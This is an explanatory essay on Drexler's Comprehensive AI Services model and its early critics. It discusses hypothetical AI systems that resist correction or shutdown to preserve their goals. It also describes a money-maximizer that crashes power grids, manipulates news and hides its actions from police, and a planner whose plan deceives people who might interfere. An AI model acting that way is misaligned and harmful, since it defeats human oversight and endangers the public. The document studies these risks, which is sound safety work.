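# Catastrophic risks in the comprehensive AI services model

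## Before 2019: the argument from goal-seeking agents and the services model that answered it

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could match and then exceed human ability at nearly every kind of work. In the model, general intelligence belongs to a large pool of AI services rather than to any one machine. An AI service is an AI system that uses bounded resources and bounded time to deliver a bounded result for a task, such as translating a book or proposing a design for a bridge. Some services build new services, so the pool comes to cover almost anything people want done.

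Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the model in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. He offered it as an alternative to the picture behind the best-known arguments about AI risk, in which a single autonomous machine with general abilities and goals in the world improves itself until nobody can control it. He called such a machine an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence".

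If building an AGI agent is optional, the fear of a catastrophe (harm on the scale of a civilization, up to human extinction) needs another basis. Drexler thought dangers would remain without such an agent, including misuse and dangerous agents that people build on purpose. How serious those dangers are depends partly on how much the older argument relied on the AGI agent.

### The argument from goal-seeking agents

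The older argument has four steps. A machine that outperforms people at nearly everything will be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve goals. A rational agent maximizes a utility function. Most open-ended goals lead to the same subgoals, such as surviving and gaining resources. So the machine will seek power and be better at getting it than the people it competes with.

The idea of such a machine goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He also worried about whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later writers mostly pictured the whole feedback loop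 inside one system that rewrites itself and also acts in the world, though a feedback loop doesn't require that.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. If an action *a* could lead to several outcomes *o*, its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

A utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as measured by one fixed function *u*. The reason for modelling a very capable system this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that an agent maximizes the expected value of some function *u* if it can rank any two gambles, its rankings never run in a circle, and they meet two further conditions on how they respond to changes in the odds. An agent without such a function must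 therefore break one of these conditions, which looks like a defect that a superintelligent system would not have.

The argument's account of what the agent would want draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended two theses that his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought to a wide readership. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. His examples include a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. He thought both would be easier to build than a machine with human-like values. The thesis implies that high intelligence would not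 ensure that a machine works out what is good and does it. Even if there are moral facts, a system could plan extremely well without grasping them.

The instrumental convergence thesis supplies the common subgoals. Some achievements raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The 2014 book covers five:

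- survival
- keeping one's goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, since a later version with different goals would no longer work toward the present ones. A misbehaving agent would therefore have reasons to resist being corrected or switched off.

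Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky saying, in a conversation around 1990, that a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could use all the matter it can reach to build more chess-playing hardware.

Bostrom hedged both theses. He states orthogonality "with some caveats", and he describes cases where an agent would have reason to change its own goals, for example so that others can trust its promises. The qualification that turned out to matter most is in his argument for self-preservation, which assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future".

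Others had already proposed building AI that is not an agent. According to Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of "tool AI" in July 2011. He then developed it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization devoted to the risk from superintelligent machines. In his definitions, which the forum post *Tools versus agents* reproduces, both tools and agents calculate which action would maximize some parameter P. An agent carries out the action, while a tool gives the user a readable summary of it, with the likely side effects and the alternatives. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might return one plan that kills everybody and another that cures every disease, and the user can discard the first. The usual reply was that anyone with a tool could easily make it an agent, and would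 often have a motive to. The definitions also have a weakness, because a tool still searches for whatever maximizes P, so avoiding a harmful plan depends heavily on the person who reads the summary. In Drexler's model, by contrast, a service may act in the world, as a self-driving car does, but its task has limits.

### From shared documents to a report

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people who worked on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute published the collection as its Technical Report 2019-1, which Oxford's archive dates to 1 January 2019. As a result of this origin, the report's forty sections overlap and can more or less stand alone, and its terms shift from one section to another. He apologized for this in the preface, explaining that the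 alternative was months of further delay. The people he thanked include Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had all done much to develop the argument he was disputing.

Drexler wrote the report because he saw a growing gap between theories that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the AI that engineers were producing. The report's evidence comes from that period, when engineers were building translation programs, image recognizers, speech transcribers and game players, most of them designed for one job. His preface says the work as a whole suggests that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, but that it raises questions about what humans might choose to do with them.

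### General intelligence as a pool of services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, contrasts AI services with agents that pursue open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A superintelligent translator would still be a service, and so would an agent that learns by trial and error, provided that its work comes in episodes that end.

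Drexler insists that "comprehensive" in CAIS means in effect the same as "general" in AGI. He takes general intelligence to be an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A person who can learn to fly a plane, read Greek or prove theorems has it, even if they have not yet done any of these. If each capability corresponds to a service, then general intelligence is itself the service of developing new services. That service consists of familiar tasks: finding out what a client wants, suggesting designs, building and training a system, testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something that comprehensive services could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable.

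The engine of the model is research automation, the step-by-step automation of the tasks that make up AI research and development. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks.

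The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the hypothesis. That is fair, because anyone who worries about superintelligence has already accepted something like it. Drexler could also point to early examples, since by 2017 researchers had used machine learning to find better network architectures, training algorithms and settings for the training process. People still had to define what the search should cover, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But even narrow automation lets researchers test their ideas faster, and some of those ideas will be about automation. The result is Good's feedback loop, spread over a whole field rather than contained in a single system that improves itself.

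The three lines above do not establish that the work must stay spread out, since a single AGI agent could also automate every research task. Drexler has a different argument for that. Designing chips, inventing training methods, building benchmarks and searching for architectures are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires universal competence. Combining them into one agent makes none of them simpler and adds requirements, because the parts must then fit inside one autonomous system that also has goals in the world.

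Drexler also points out that in the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and seizing control. Developers would therefore have a powerful AI-building capability before anything dangerous existed, and could use it for ordinary research. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that they would use it that way. Drexler writes that people "will (or readily could)" have general services before AGI agents, which combines two quite different forecasts.

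### Building a system and using it

Drexler thought it a mistake, carried over from how people learn, to imagine an AI that changes as it works. In AI, the system that learns can be separate from the system that performs, and each released version can be a fixed piece of software. He uses self-driving cars to show why a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time a lone car would need, and each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/*N*. The centre can also test an upgrade before any car receives it.

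The separation matters for safety because a finished product then needs no machinery for building AI. A translation program has no use for an AI developer's skills, which would only make it slower and more expensive. Since the product does not rewrite itself, testers can examine the same thing that customers will use. The systems that build these stable products are also stable, and the open-ended growth in what AI can do happens in the development process, where people can inspect it at many points.

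If rivals are racing to automate research, each has a reason to take humans out of the process because they slow it down. Drexler answers this worry by separating basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, architectures and training methods, which feed straight back into more research. He argues that it can safely run very fast because an improved training method doesn't affect the world until somebody builds something with it. Applications do affect the world, but they are outside this fast research loop.

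He then distinguishes three ways people can be involved. They can participate in the research, which may delay it, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it by watching where information and computing resources go and what the new components can do. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so keeping them slows research little or not at all. Human involvement doesn't slow the development of applications either, because finding out what people want is part of making the product.

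This is a good answer to the claim that speed and oversight must conflict, but it does less to show that the oversight would work. In that section, Drexler sets aside what kinds of misbehaviour the monitors should look for, how they should intervene, and the problems of application development.

### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

Drexler accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem but objects that its conditions are so easy to meet that we learn very little from a system meeting them. A system violates them only if it makes choices that no utility function could explain. A system makes no such choices if it never acts, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. A translation program is a fixed function that takes in one string of text and puts out another. Engineers can improve its translations by giving it any amount of knowledge and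 reasoning ability, but this will not give it preferences about the future of the world. It can be called a rational agent, but the older argument needs a utility function that ranges over the whole world and a long stretch of time, which the theorem does not provide.

Many rational services also do not necessarily add up to one big maximizer. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of separate agents, and game theory has well-known cases in which rational agents reach a result that all of them like less than another available one. Clients can even benefit from conflict between services, for example when one proposes a plan and a rival looks for faults in it. Drexler considered unintended agent-like behaviour in combined services a real concern, but he argued that nobody could infer it from the rationality of the individual services.

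Drexler also drew a reassuring conclusion from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had used to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a highly intelligent system can also have the goal of translating a sentence and then stopping. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals, which Drexler took to imply that it doesn't cover all of them. On his reading, it applies to goals that concern the future and have no definite end. A system whose task ends this afternoon would waste its time by trying to acquire resources.

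Suppose a task is worth *v* if the system completes it by a deadline, and nothing otherwise. The system could first acquire extra resources, giving up something worth *c* to raise its chance of success by *d*. This is worthwhile only if *d* × *v* is greater than *c*. If the resources would arrive after the deadline, *d* is zero and the system just loses *c*. Now suppose instead that the goal comes up again in every future period and the resources keep helping. Over *n* periods the gain is *n* × *d* × *v*, but the system gives up *c* only once, so almost any such effort to acquire resources is worthwhile if *n* is large enough.

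The same sum shows that a narrow subject is not enough to make a goal "bounded". Minsky's chess machine has a very narrow goal, one game, but it has to play the best possible game, with no deadline and no penalty for using resources. So *c* is zero, and any tiny gain in *d* justifies more hardware. The definition of a service therefore needs to limit resources and time as well as the result, and somebody has to build the system so that those limits count.

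Drexler argues that optimizing a system for a task constrains it, because optimization strips away whatever the task does not need. Writers on AI risk had often treated "optimization power" as the source of danger, on the grounds that the harder a system optimizes, the stranger and more drastic its plans become. Drexler's view is that a system optimized for one task loses other abilities, as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, a developer who rewards a translation program for quality and penalizes it for using computation will end up with a program that spends its computation on translating. Well-optimized components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can also set the penalty above the market price of computation to remove planning and modelling that the job does not require.

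He states explicitly that the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and that developers must penalize resource use and side effects that people would care about. Stronger optimization makes a system safer under those conditions, but the older worry still applies without them. Even when they hold, optimization removes only abilities that incur a substantial penalty and don't help with the task. An ability can therefore survive if it incurs almost no penalty, or if it helps with the task but is dangerous elsewhere.

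Drexler's use of orthogonality also has a gap. Bostrom had noted years before, in a footnote, that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. He meant this as a caution for people who hoped to install good values, but it applies equally to installing narrow ones. Orthogonality shows that a superintelligent system with a bounded goal could exist. Whether ordinary training would produce one is an empirical question, and to answer it Drexler has to rely on the effects of optimization and on the record of the systems that existed at the time.

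### Two cases: translation and cancer research

Translation is the report's main example because it separates how much a system knows from how much it does, which people tend to confuse. To translate any text as well as a person could, a system would have to understand sport, chemistry, jokes and human motives. Google's translation systems were already moving in that direction. Google trained them on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one version handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the model for a single pair. That version encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly regardless of their language, which suggests that it represented something like meaning. Its task was still to take in text and produce a translation, and Drexler sees no reason why that should change at a superintelligent level.

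The task of building the translator is also bounded. The training examples, the measure of success and the limits on computation define the task, so nobody has to write a formal definition of good translation and hope that it contains no loophole. This removes one classic fear, that a powerful system will follow a badly worded instruction to the letter.

Translation, though, is close to the best case for the services model, because each job ends in minutes, the program doesn't need to remember anything between jobs, and a bilingual reader can check the result. Drexler expected a wide range of other tasks to fit this pattern, but he called the extent of that range an open question.

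Eric Drexler took a harder test case, cancer research, from the argument he was answering. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opens with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. The example depends on the system having one enormous goal and treating everything else as a means to it.

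Drexler observes that people divide biomedical research into many different tasks rather than treating it as one enormous task. Scientists develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems. Others allocate money, manage projects and review competing proposals. Physicians treat patients, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the work. AI could take over the technical and managerial tasks piece by piece. One service might model how a tumour grows, another might plan an experiment for a particular laboratory, and a third might compare the result with rival findings. None of these services has the goal of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to kidnap people in pursuit of that goal.

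In Drexler's account, people supervise the work at the points where they already do. Spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment all call for human supervision, often by law, so he treats it as part of the task rather than a drag on it. AI could improve that supervision. One service could describe a complicated research plan by its likely consequences for people. Another could learn from news, history, law and fiction what humans approve and disapprove of, predict which parts of the plan people would object to, and direct scarce human attention to those parts.

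The division is convincing for the laboratory work but less so for the management. A service that allocates a research budget over ten years has a long-term goal, and more money and influence would help it reach that goal. The model's remedy is to divide this job into bounded decisions too, with people choosing among proposals. Whether the pieces would then stay harmless together depends on how someone arranges them. Drexler grants that safe and unsafe arrangements are both easy to imagine. He thinks it reasonable to expect that continuing safety research will produce ways to automate the work thoroughly without extraordinary risks, but the example does not prove that it will.

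He argues that if safe development takes little extra effort, then unsafe development is best seen as something that bad actors do. This shifts the debate about danger from the machine's goals to the conduct of its builders.

### A forecast and a piece of advice

Drexler presents the services model as both a prediction about AI and a plan for making it safe. He describes how developers were already producing separate systems for separate tasks and automating more and more of the production, and he recommends that they continue deliberately, with guidelines if necessary. He considered it fortunate that the prediction and the plan coincide, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do.

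The model is also most vulnerable where its description and its advice coincide. As long as the description holds, developers lose almost nothing by following the advice. If they came to find open-ended agents more useful or more profitable than bounded services, the advice might still be good, but following it would mean giving up some of that usefulness or profit. Drexler argued at length that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", since services could do whatever people wanted such agents for. But he thought people would probably build them anyway unless someone actively prevented it, because so many wanted to realize the dream of AGI. He also saw no bright line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, and a set of services that can build any AI system to order can also build an AGI agent unless somebody forbids it.

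## January 2019: the dangers the report still named, and how grave it said they were

Drexler discusses the dangers of his own model in "The AI-services model brings ample risks", a section of about four pages in a report of nearly two hundred. He begins with the benefits, saying that services would weaken the practical case for building AGI agents and would help people manage any agents that somebody built anyway. He then describes five ways services could do harm.

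| Danger | How it arises | Severity stated | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI agents built with services | Someone uses AI-building services to make a general, autonomous, self-modifying system | "catastrophic or even existential", if nobody directs or constrains the agent properly | Research on using services to reduce the risk, including help with building safe agents |
| Bad actors | People who already use AI to do harm get stronger tools | None | AI that detects bad actors and defends against them; study of new policies |
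| Disruptive applications | A service that helps one party threatens another's business, job, privacy or military security | None | No technical remedy; he points to political, legal and economic questions |
| Seductive applications | Systems please the people they harm, as addictive games do | None, though he sees "enormous scope" for it | None; the questions may be intractable |
| Emergent agent-like behaviour | Services that work together start to act like an agent that nobody designed | "potentially risky" | Research on reliable, transparent design and on the conditions that produce agents |

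Most of the remedies are proposals for further study. The entry on bad actors is especially thin, but a section on monitoring gives some idea of how detection might work. A system that organizes food production could call on services for preparing and delivering food without raising suspicion, but calling on services for making neurotoxins to put in the food might trigger a warning.

Drexler leaves competition off the list, although it makes several of the listed dangers worse, and discusses it in separate passages elsewhere. Developers who compete for users may find that appealing advice sells better than good advice. Armies and trading firms have to hand fast, tactical decisions to machines or lose to rivals that do, though he expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves. And if one group automates its research with tools it keeps to itself, it could pull far ahead of everyone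 else. He accepts Bostrom's view that such a lead could give that group a decisive advantage in shaping the world's future. He never treats these problems as a single danger or says how large it would be.

### What the word "catastrophic" refers to

The word "catastrophic" occurs nine times in the body of the report, three of them in denials. Drexler writes that current technology presents no catastrophic risks, and that the gradual arrival of services should give people plenty of experience with AI behaviour that is "problematic (yet not catastrophic)". He also writes that developers can use strong optimization to shape systems that do many jobs with "little or no catastrophic risk".

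Five more concern the AGI agent of the older argument. Two are about runaway self-improvement and the threats that would follow, and one is about planning systems that turn out to pursue their own goals. The other two come from his discussion of cancer research, where he argues that dividing the work avoids "catastrophic problems of value alignment" and cites Bostrom on agents whose seemingly narrow goals could lead them to catastrophic acts.

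The remaining use of the word is in the entry on agents that people build with the help of services, and it is the only one that refers to a danger his own model creates. "Existential" occurs once in the body of the report, in the same sentence. The abbreviation "x-risk", for existential risk, appears twice, once in a statement that current AI research is safe in that sense and once in a suggestion that much of the solution to such risk probably lies within the services model.

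Drexler treats misuse as an important danger but never specifies how much harm it could do. He calls bad actors "a crucial concern" and expects the "leading concern" in AI-enabled communication to be people who use it to deceive others for profit and power. He comes closest to describing the scale of harm when he warns that fast progress will widen the scope for bad choices and "potentially severe risks", and that human oversight alone cannot prevent "enormous problems" when systems give people what they think they want.

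One passage in the report divides the dangers into conventional and extreme risks. The conventional risks are unpredictable failures, adversarial manipulation, crime, destabilizing military uses and economic disruption. The report connects the extreme risks with broadly capable systems that may plan and act on their own. Misuse is therefore a conventional risk. But a destabilizing military application could start a war between nuclear powers, so "conventional" seems to describe how familiar a danger is more than how many people it could kill.

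### Agents that people build on purpose

The one danger that Drexler calls existential starts with someone using the pool of AI services to build an AGI agent. In his model, the services would give anyone who wanted such an agent superhuman engineering help, so they "would lower barriers" to building one, which many people thought would require a conceptual breakthrough.

Drexler expected scientific curiosity and the dream of AGI to create demand for AGI. He did not expect military or economic competition to do so, since services could meet those needs. Still, he granted that people would want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that some of these fit the model of a utility maximizer quite naturally. His account of how AI progresses no longer included the utility maximizer, but customers might still want one built.

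Once such an agent exists, the older argument largely applies to it, because Drexler had argued against expecting power-seeking only for bounded tasks, and this agent's goals are open-ended. But the agent would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent services, and Drexler thought a well-prepared world could use them to contain it. Whether the danger is existential therefore depends on how well people prepare, and he made no forecast about that.

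### The money-maximizing system

Drexler's most concrete example is a system whose objective is to maximize the net flow of money into certain accounts. Its owner trains it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Drexler imagines giving the system full access to the internet, including whatever AI services exist by then, and asks what it might do with a short position. He calls the example "unpleasantly realistic".

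A short position pays when a price falls. The trader borrows *n* shares, sells them at price *p*₀, buys them back later at *p*₁ and returns them to the lender. Before fees, the profit is

*n* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

For example, two million shares sold at $50 and bought back at $30 bring in $40 million. The system could earn this by noticing before anyone else that a company is in trouble. It could also cause the trouble, and Drexler mentions manipulating the news and crashing a power grid as ways to do so. The profit is the same either way, and the objective doesn't account for the people who lose their electricity, so sabotage scores higher if it costs less than honest forecasting.

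In this case, acquiring resources is the system's goal from the start, so the instrumental convergence thesis isn't needed to explain why it seeks them. The system would also have reasons to adopt other subgoals. Better models of how people react to news would increase its profits over many trades, and hiding what it has done would help keep the police from freezing the accounts and cutting off its income.

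The example also helps explain why Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Suppose the owner caps the profit at $1 million and sets a deadline of Friday. The system's goal is now limited enough that building an empire would not help it meet that goal. But crashing the grid may still be the easiest way to make $1 million by Friday. The owner would also have to restrict what the system can do, perhaps to trades on one exchange that a person has approved, and penalize it for harm to others. Each limit means less income or more work for the owner. An owner who relaxed the limits one at a time would turn a service into a dangerous agent without crossing any obvious boundary.

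The example closes a section that is otherwise reassuring about reinforcement learning. In that section, Drexler relies on the usual separation between building a system and using it, but he adds that "levels can be collapsed". For instance, an owner could let the money-maximizer keep learning from its live earnings, leaving testers no finished version to examine.

Drexler returns several times to AI systems that pursue money as an open-ended goal. He gives wealth maximization over the internet as an example of what bad actors might do with strongly optimized AI. He writes that autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint "could engender enormous risks". In the section on dangers, he considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that people will build agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and says that these present "particularly difficult problems". This is hard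 to reconcile with his claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value, because a money-maximizer could be very valuable to its owner even if everyone else would be better off with bounded services.

### Accidents as the work of bad actors

Drexler would tend to count a blackout caused by the money-maximizer as the work of a bad actor, even if its owner never imagined that it would touch a power grid. Most people would call that an accident, but he puts unsafe development in the bad-actor class wherever safety costs little. In another section he groups AI systems that are "radically unsafe" with those that "serve abhorrent purposes", and he includes in the class any action that brings on the classic risks of AGI agents. The class therefore ranges from petty fraud to human extinction caused by those agents.

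This argument makes some sense, because others can hold a developer responsible for choosing a dangerous method when a safe one is cheap and well known. It also corrects a tendency in the older literature to treat disaster as something that happens to well-meaning programmers.

Firms can still be negligent when safety is cheap. Suppose a $1 million test would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. On average, the test would prevent $100 million of damage, far more than it costs. But a firm worth $500 million cannot lose more than $500 million, so the test would save it at most $500,000 on average. A firm that considers only its own finances would therefore skip the test, without malice or miscalculation.

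The label fits honest error even less well, because developers must know which precautions matter before they can weigh the burden of taking them. Drexler gives several reasons to expect such errors. He writes that keeping to the services model "by no means guarantees" good behaviour or good outcomes, "even when applied with good intentions". He expects unintended, perverse interactions among services to be routine. At the end of the money example, he says that having the means to control a system "precludes neither accidents nor abuse". He also writes that some AI systems might deserve moral treatment as persons, and that people who failed to give it could inadvertently do them grave harm.

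Drexler expects developers to learn from experience how to avoid honest mistakes. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and physicists ran low-power chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion. He expects advanced AI systems to have simpler predecessors too, and developers to learn from their failures what to watch for. This is a good answer to faults that show up at small scale, but a weaker one if capabilities grow so fast that developers have little time to learn from one generation before the next arrives. Drexler concedes that the potential for swift change will be "unprecedented" if the computers of the day are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI, and he says safety would then depend on "informed caution and a security mindset".

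The choice of label affects how people respond to the danger. Detection and defence, Drexler's remedies for bad actors, work best against someone with a suspicious purpose. Monitoring for neurotoxins in the food supply could easily miss a reputable laboratory that had skipped a test, or one that had run every known test and overlooked something. Legal liability might persuade the first laboratory to behave differently, but the second needs better knowledge. Drexler uses a more fitting word, one that at least covers people who mean no harm, in his section on engineering design. He says there that classic agent problems will arise either in bounded contexts or from "reckless choices" in development.

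### Disruption without a bad actor

AI applications can be disruptive without a bad actor. Drexler writes that "one person's service may be another person's threat". An accounting program, for example, serves the firm that buys it but threatens the accountant's job. Because the firm and the accountant both have legitimate interests, Drexler leaves the problem to politics, law and economics. He points in particular to AI systems that learn to act flexibly in the physical world, as people do, and could bring disruptive competition to settings as different as industrial parks and battlefields.

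Drexler lists employment beside military security and gives no magnitude for either, though losing a war is a graver harm than losing a job. Elsewhere in the report, a section on defence provides material for a graver argument. He notes there that deterrence relies on offensive weapons, so the steps one country takes for its own safety alarm its rivals and feed an arms race. For example, a service that could locate every submarine in the ocean would reassure the navy that bought it and threaten any country that keeps its nuclear deterrent at sea. A government that feared losing its deterrent might use it first, causing a catastrophe even though every AI system had done only its bounded task. Drexler doesn't take the argument this far, but nothing in his model rules out such an outcome.

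### More avoidable, but sooner

The preface raises concerns about what people might do with AI, and Drexler adds a warning about timing in his conclusions. He writes that failures, abuse and economic disruption are likely to arrive sooner than people expect, "and perhaps in more acute forms". Extreme risks "may be relatively avoidable", but they too could arise sooner than expected.

He expected research automation to bring this speed, and he thought the common belief that rapid progress had to wait for a self-improving agent had encouraged "skepticism and complacency". He also argued that computers were probably fast enough already. To estimate this, he took a machine that Nvidia sold in 2017 for $150,000, which could perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. For a given task, he compared the fraction of the machine that an AI system needs in order to work at human speed with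 the fraction of the brain's activity that a person might need for something equivalent:

*R* = (fraction of the brain) ÷ (fraction of the machine)

An *R* of 1 would mean that the machine and the brain have the same capacity. A speech-recognition system used about a millionth of the machine's capacity. If the equivalent work takes a thousandth of the brain's, *R* is 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁶, or 1,000. The same method gave about 100 for both image recognition and translation.

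Drexler acknowledges that the brain fractions are informed guesses, and he reports other, much lower estimates. Those based on simulating the brain at various levels of detail put the machine's capacity anywhere from one brain down to a ten-millionth of one. If his figures are roughly right, though, what was missing was software, and once it existed, a great many people could afford to run it, including careless and malicious people.

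An extreme disaster can happen by a given date only if the necessary capability exists by then and somebody uses it without adequate constraints. In his conclusion, Drexler makes the first condition look more likely than many people had assumed and offers ways to make the second less likely, but he gives no probability for either. The conditions are not independent, because faster progress leaves less time to agree on constraints and build defences.

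In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described his model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". His forecast of how quickly AI will advance is descriptive. His view that extreme risks are relatively avoidable relies on the prescriptive part, because it assumes that most developers will keep to bounded services and that somebody will restrain the rest.

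## 2019: whether the first readers found a case for catastrophe in the report

Drexler did not say how severe most of the dangers in his report could be, so its first readers made their own judgments, which ranged from plane crashes to human extinction. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), published on his blog Thinking Complete, Richard Ngo called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. He and another early reader, Peter McCluskey, questioned whether people would have an incentive to keep to services. Other readers asked what could still go wrong if they did.

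### One wrong action

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of the report on LessWrong in January 2019. He wrote that the model does not bring safety automatically, because AI systems would still take high-impact actions, and even a single wrong one "could be catastrophic". Drexler had used "catastrophic" for only one danger of his own model, agents that people build on purpose. Shah applied the word to AI services in general, though the only route to catastrophe he described was a system of services that starts to behave like an agent. Shah's summary doesn't use the word "existential".

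He didn't explain how a single service could do so much damage, but the definition of a service allows for it. The definition limits what a service uses and delivers, but a small output can still have enormous consequences. For example, a program that a government uses to check whether a radar trace is a missile might run for ten seconds, use hardly any resources and return one word.

Shah wanted safety researchers to write down the best development practices, such as checking every plan against a model of what humans would disapprove of. He also doubted Drexler's reassurance that testers can examine a finished product because it no longer changes. Shah pointed out that a system trained by reinforcement learning may still learn or plan while people are using it, for instance if it has access to an external memory.

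Drexler replied by email, and Shah published extracts with his permission. Drexler wrote that people expect AGI agents to be more flexible or efficient than services because of an "illusion of simplicity" created by hiding the mechanism in an opaque box. He also repeated that optimization normally constrains a system. Both points are relevant to whether anyone needs an AGI agent, but they don't affect how much harm one wrong action by a service could do.

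After the exchange, Shah concluded that he and Drexler disagreed about whether advanced systems would stay modular and transparent. Shah expected opaque, closely integrated systems to gradually replace them. He was less sure that they disagreed about whether an integrated system would have long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to expect systems that specialize in bounded tasks, but he still worried about "inner optimizers", trained systems that turn out to search for ways to reach some goal of their own. He didn't know what Drexler thought about that.

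### Would there be time to prepare?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about AI risk, objected to Drexler's plan for containing a dangerous agent. The plan has four steps, which Wei Dai took from Drexler's own summary of it:

1. Extremely capable services can exist before any AGI agent does.
2. People can use those services to strengthen their defences.
3. If nobody opposes these preparations, the defences can become very strong.
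4. Strong defences can constrain a dangerous agent.

Wei Dai did not see why there would be an unopposed period. If services are that capable, somebody could connect one that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet, which would almost immediately produce something close to an AGI agent. The chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a motive to hurry. Drexler had argued that services *can* come before AGI agents, but the plan works only if they come well before.

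Shah suspected that Drexler would say an agent built in a hurry would not be much more capable than the services around it. Shah disagreed, because he expected a unified agent to outperform separate services at most tasks. Wei Dai doubted that Drexler thought hurried agents would be so limited. If Drexler did think so, Wei Dai argued, ordinary policing and military defence would be enough, and Drexler would have had no reason to write a section about defending against AGI. Wei Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected a delay because people widely thought that AGI agents required conceptual breakthroughs. That expectation is a weak basis for the plan, because Drexler also warned that services would lower the barriers to building such an agent, which would leave less time to prepare.

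Wei Dai then asked what would happen if somebody told a planning service to cure cancer. The question assumed that somebody in a hurry had removed the step that makes plans readable for humans and sent the plans straight to a machine. The service could finish on time and within budget, and still return a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that this could happen. He said the dangerous subgoals would be "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner, and thought this would make them easier to find and fix, though he could not fully explain why.

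This example is the clearest route to extinction that any early reader described. The planner has no goals of its own and would not resist being switched off, so the catastrophe requires only a bad plan and a person reckless enough to carry it out without reading it.

McCluskey thought Drexler would reject "cure cancer" as too broad a task and have people divide it up. As he read the report, senior decision makers would have access to strategic planning services and would probably deny that access to everyone else. This works only if fairly responsible organizations develop the services well before others can build anything as powerful. McCluskey found that plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. Shah, who shared some of Drexler's intuitions, agreed that the timing was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

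Wei Dai's other complaint concerned what he called human safety problems. People may judge badly when AI changes their circumstances faster than they can adapt, even if every AI system does as they ask. Drexler framed the remaining problem as what humans might choose to do with their new capabilities. Wei Dai preferred to ask how to design systems of humans and AI together to minimize total risk. Drexler had told him that two problems he had written about were "critically important", and he was disappointed that the final report gave the subject only three short paragraphs.

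Shah was more hopeful because people could build services for this too, such as one that estimates how disruptive a new technology would be or one that points out its users' blind spots. Wei Dai replied that such a service would have few past cases to learn from, and that one based on narrow methods could easily miss whatever was new about the situation. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies.

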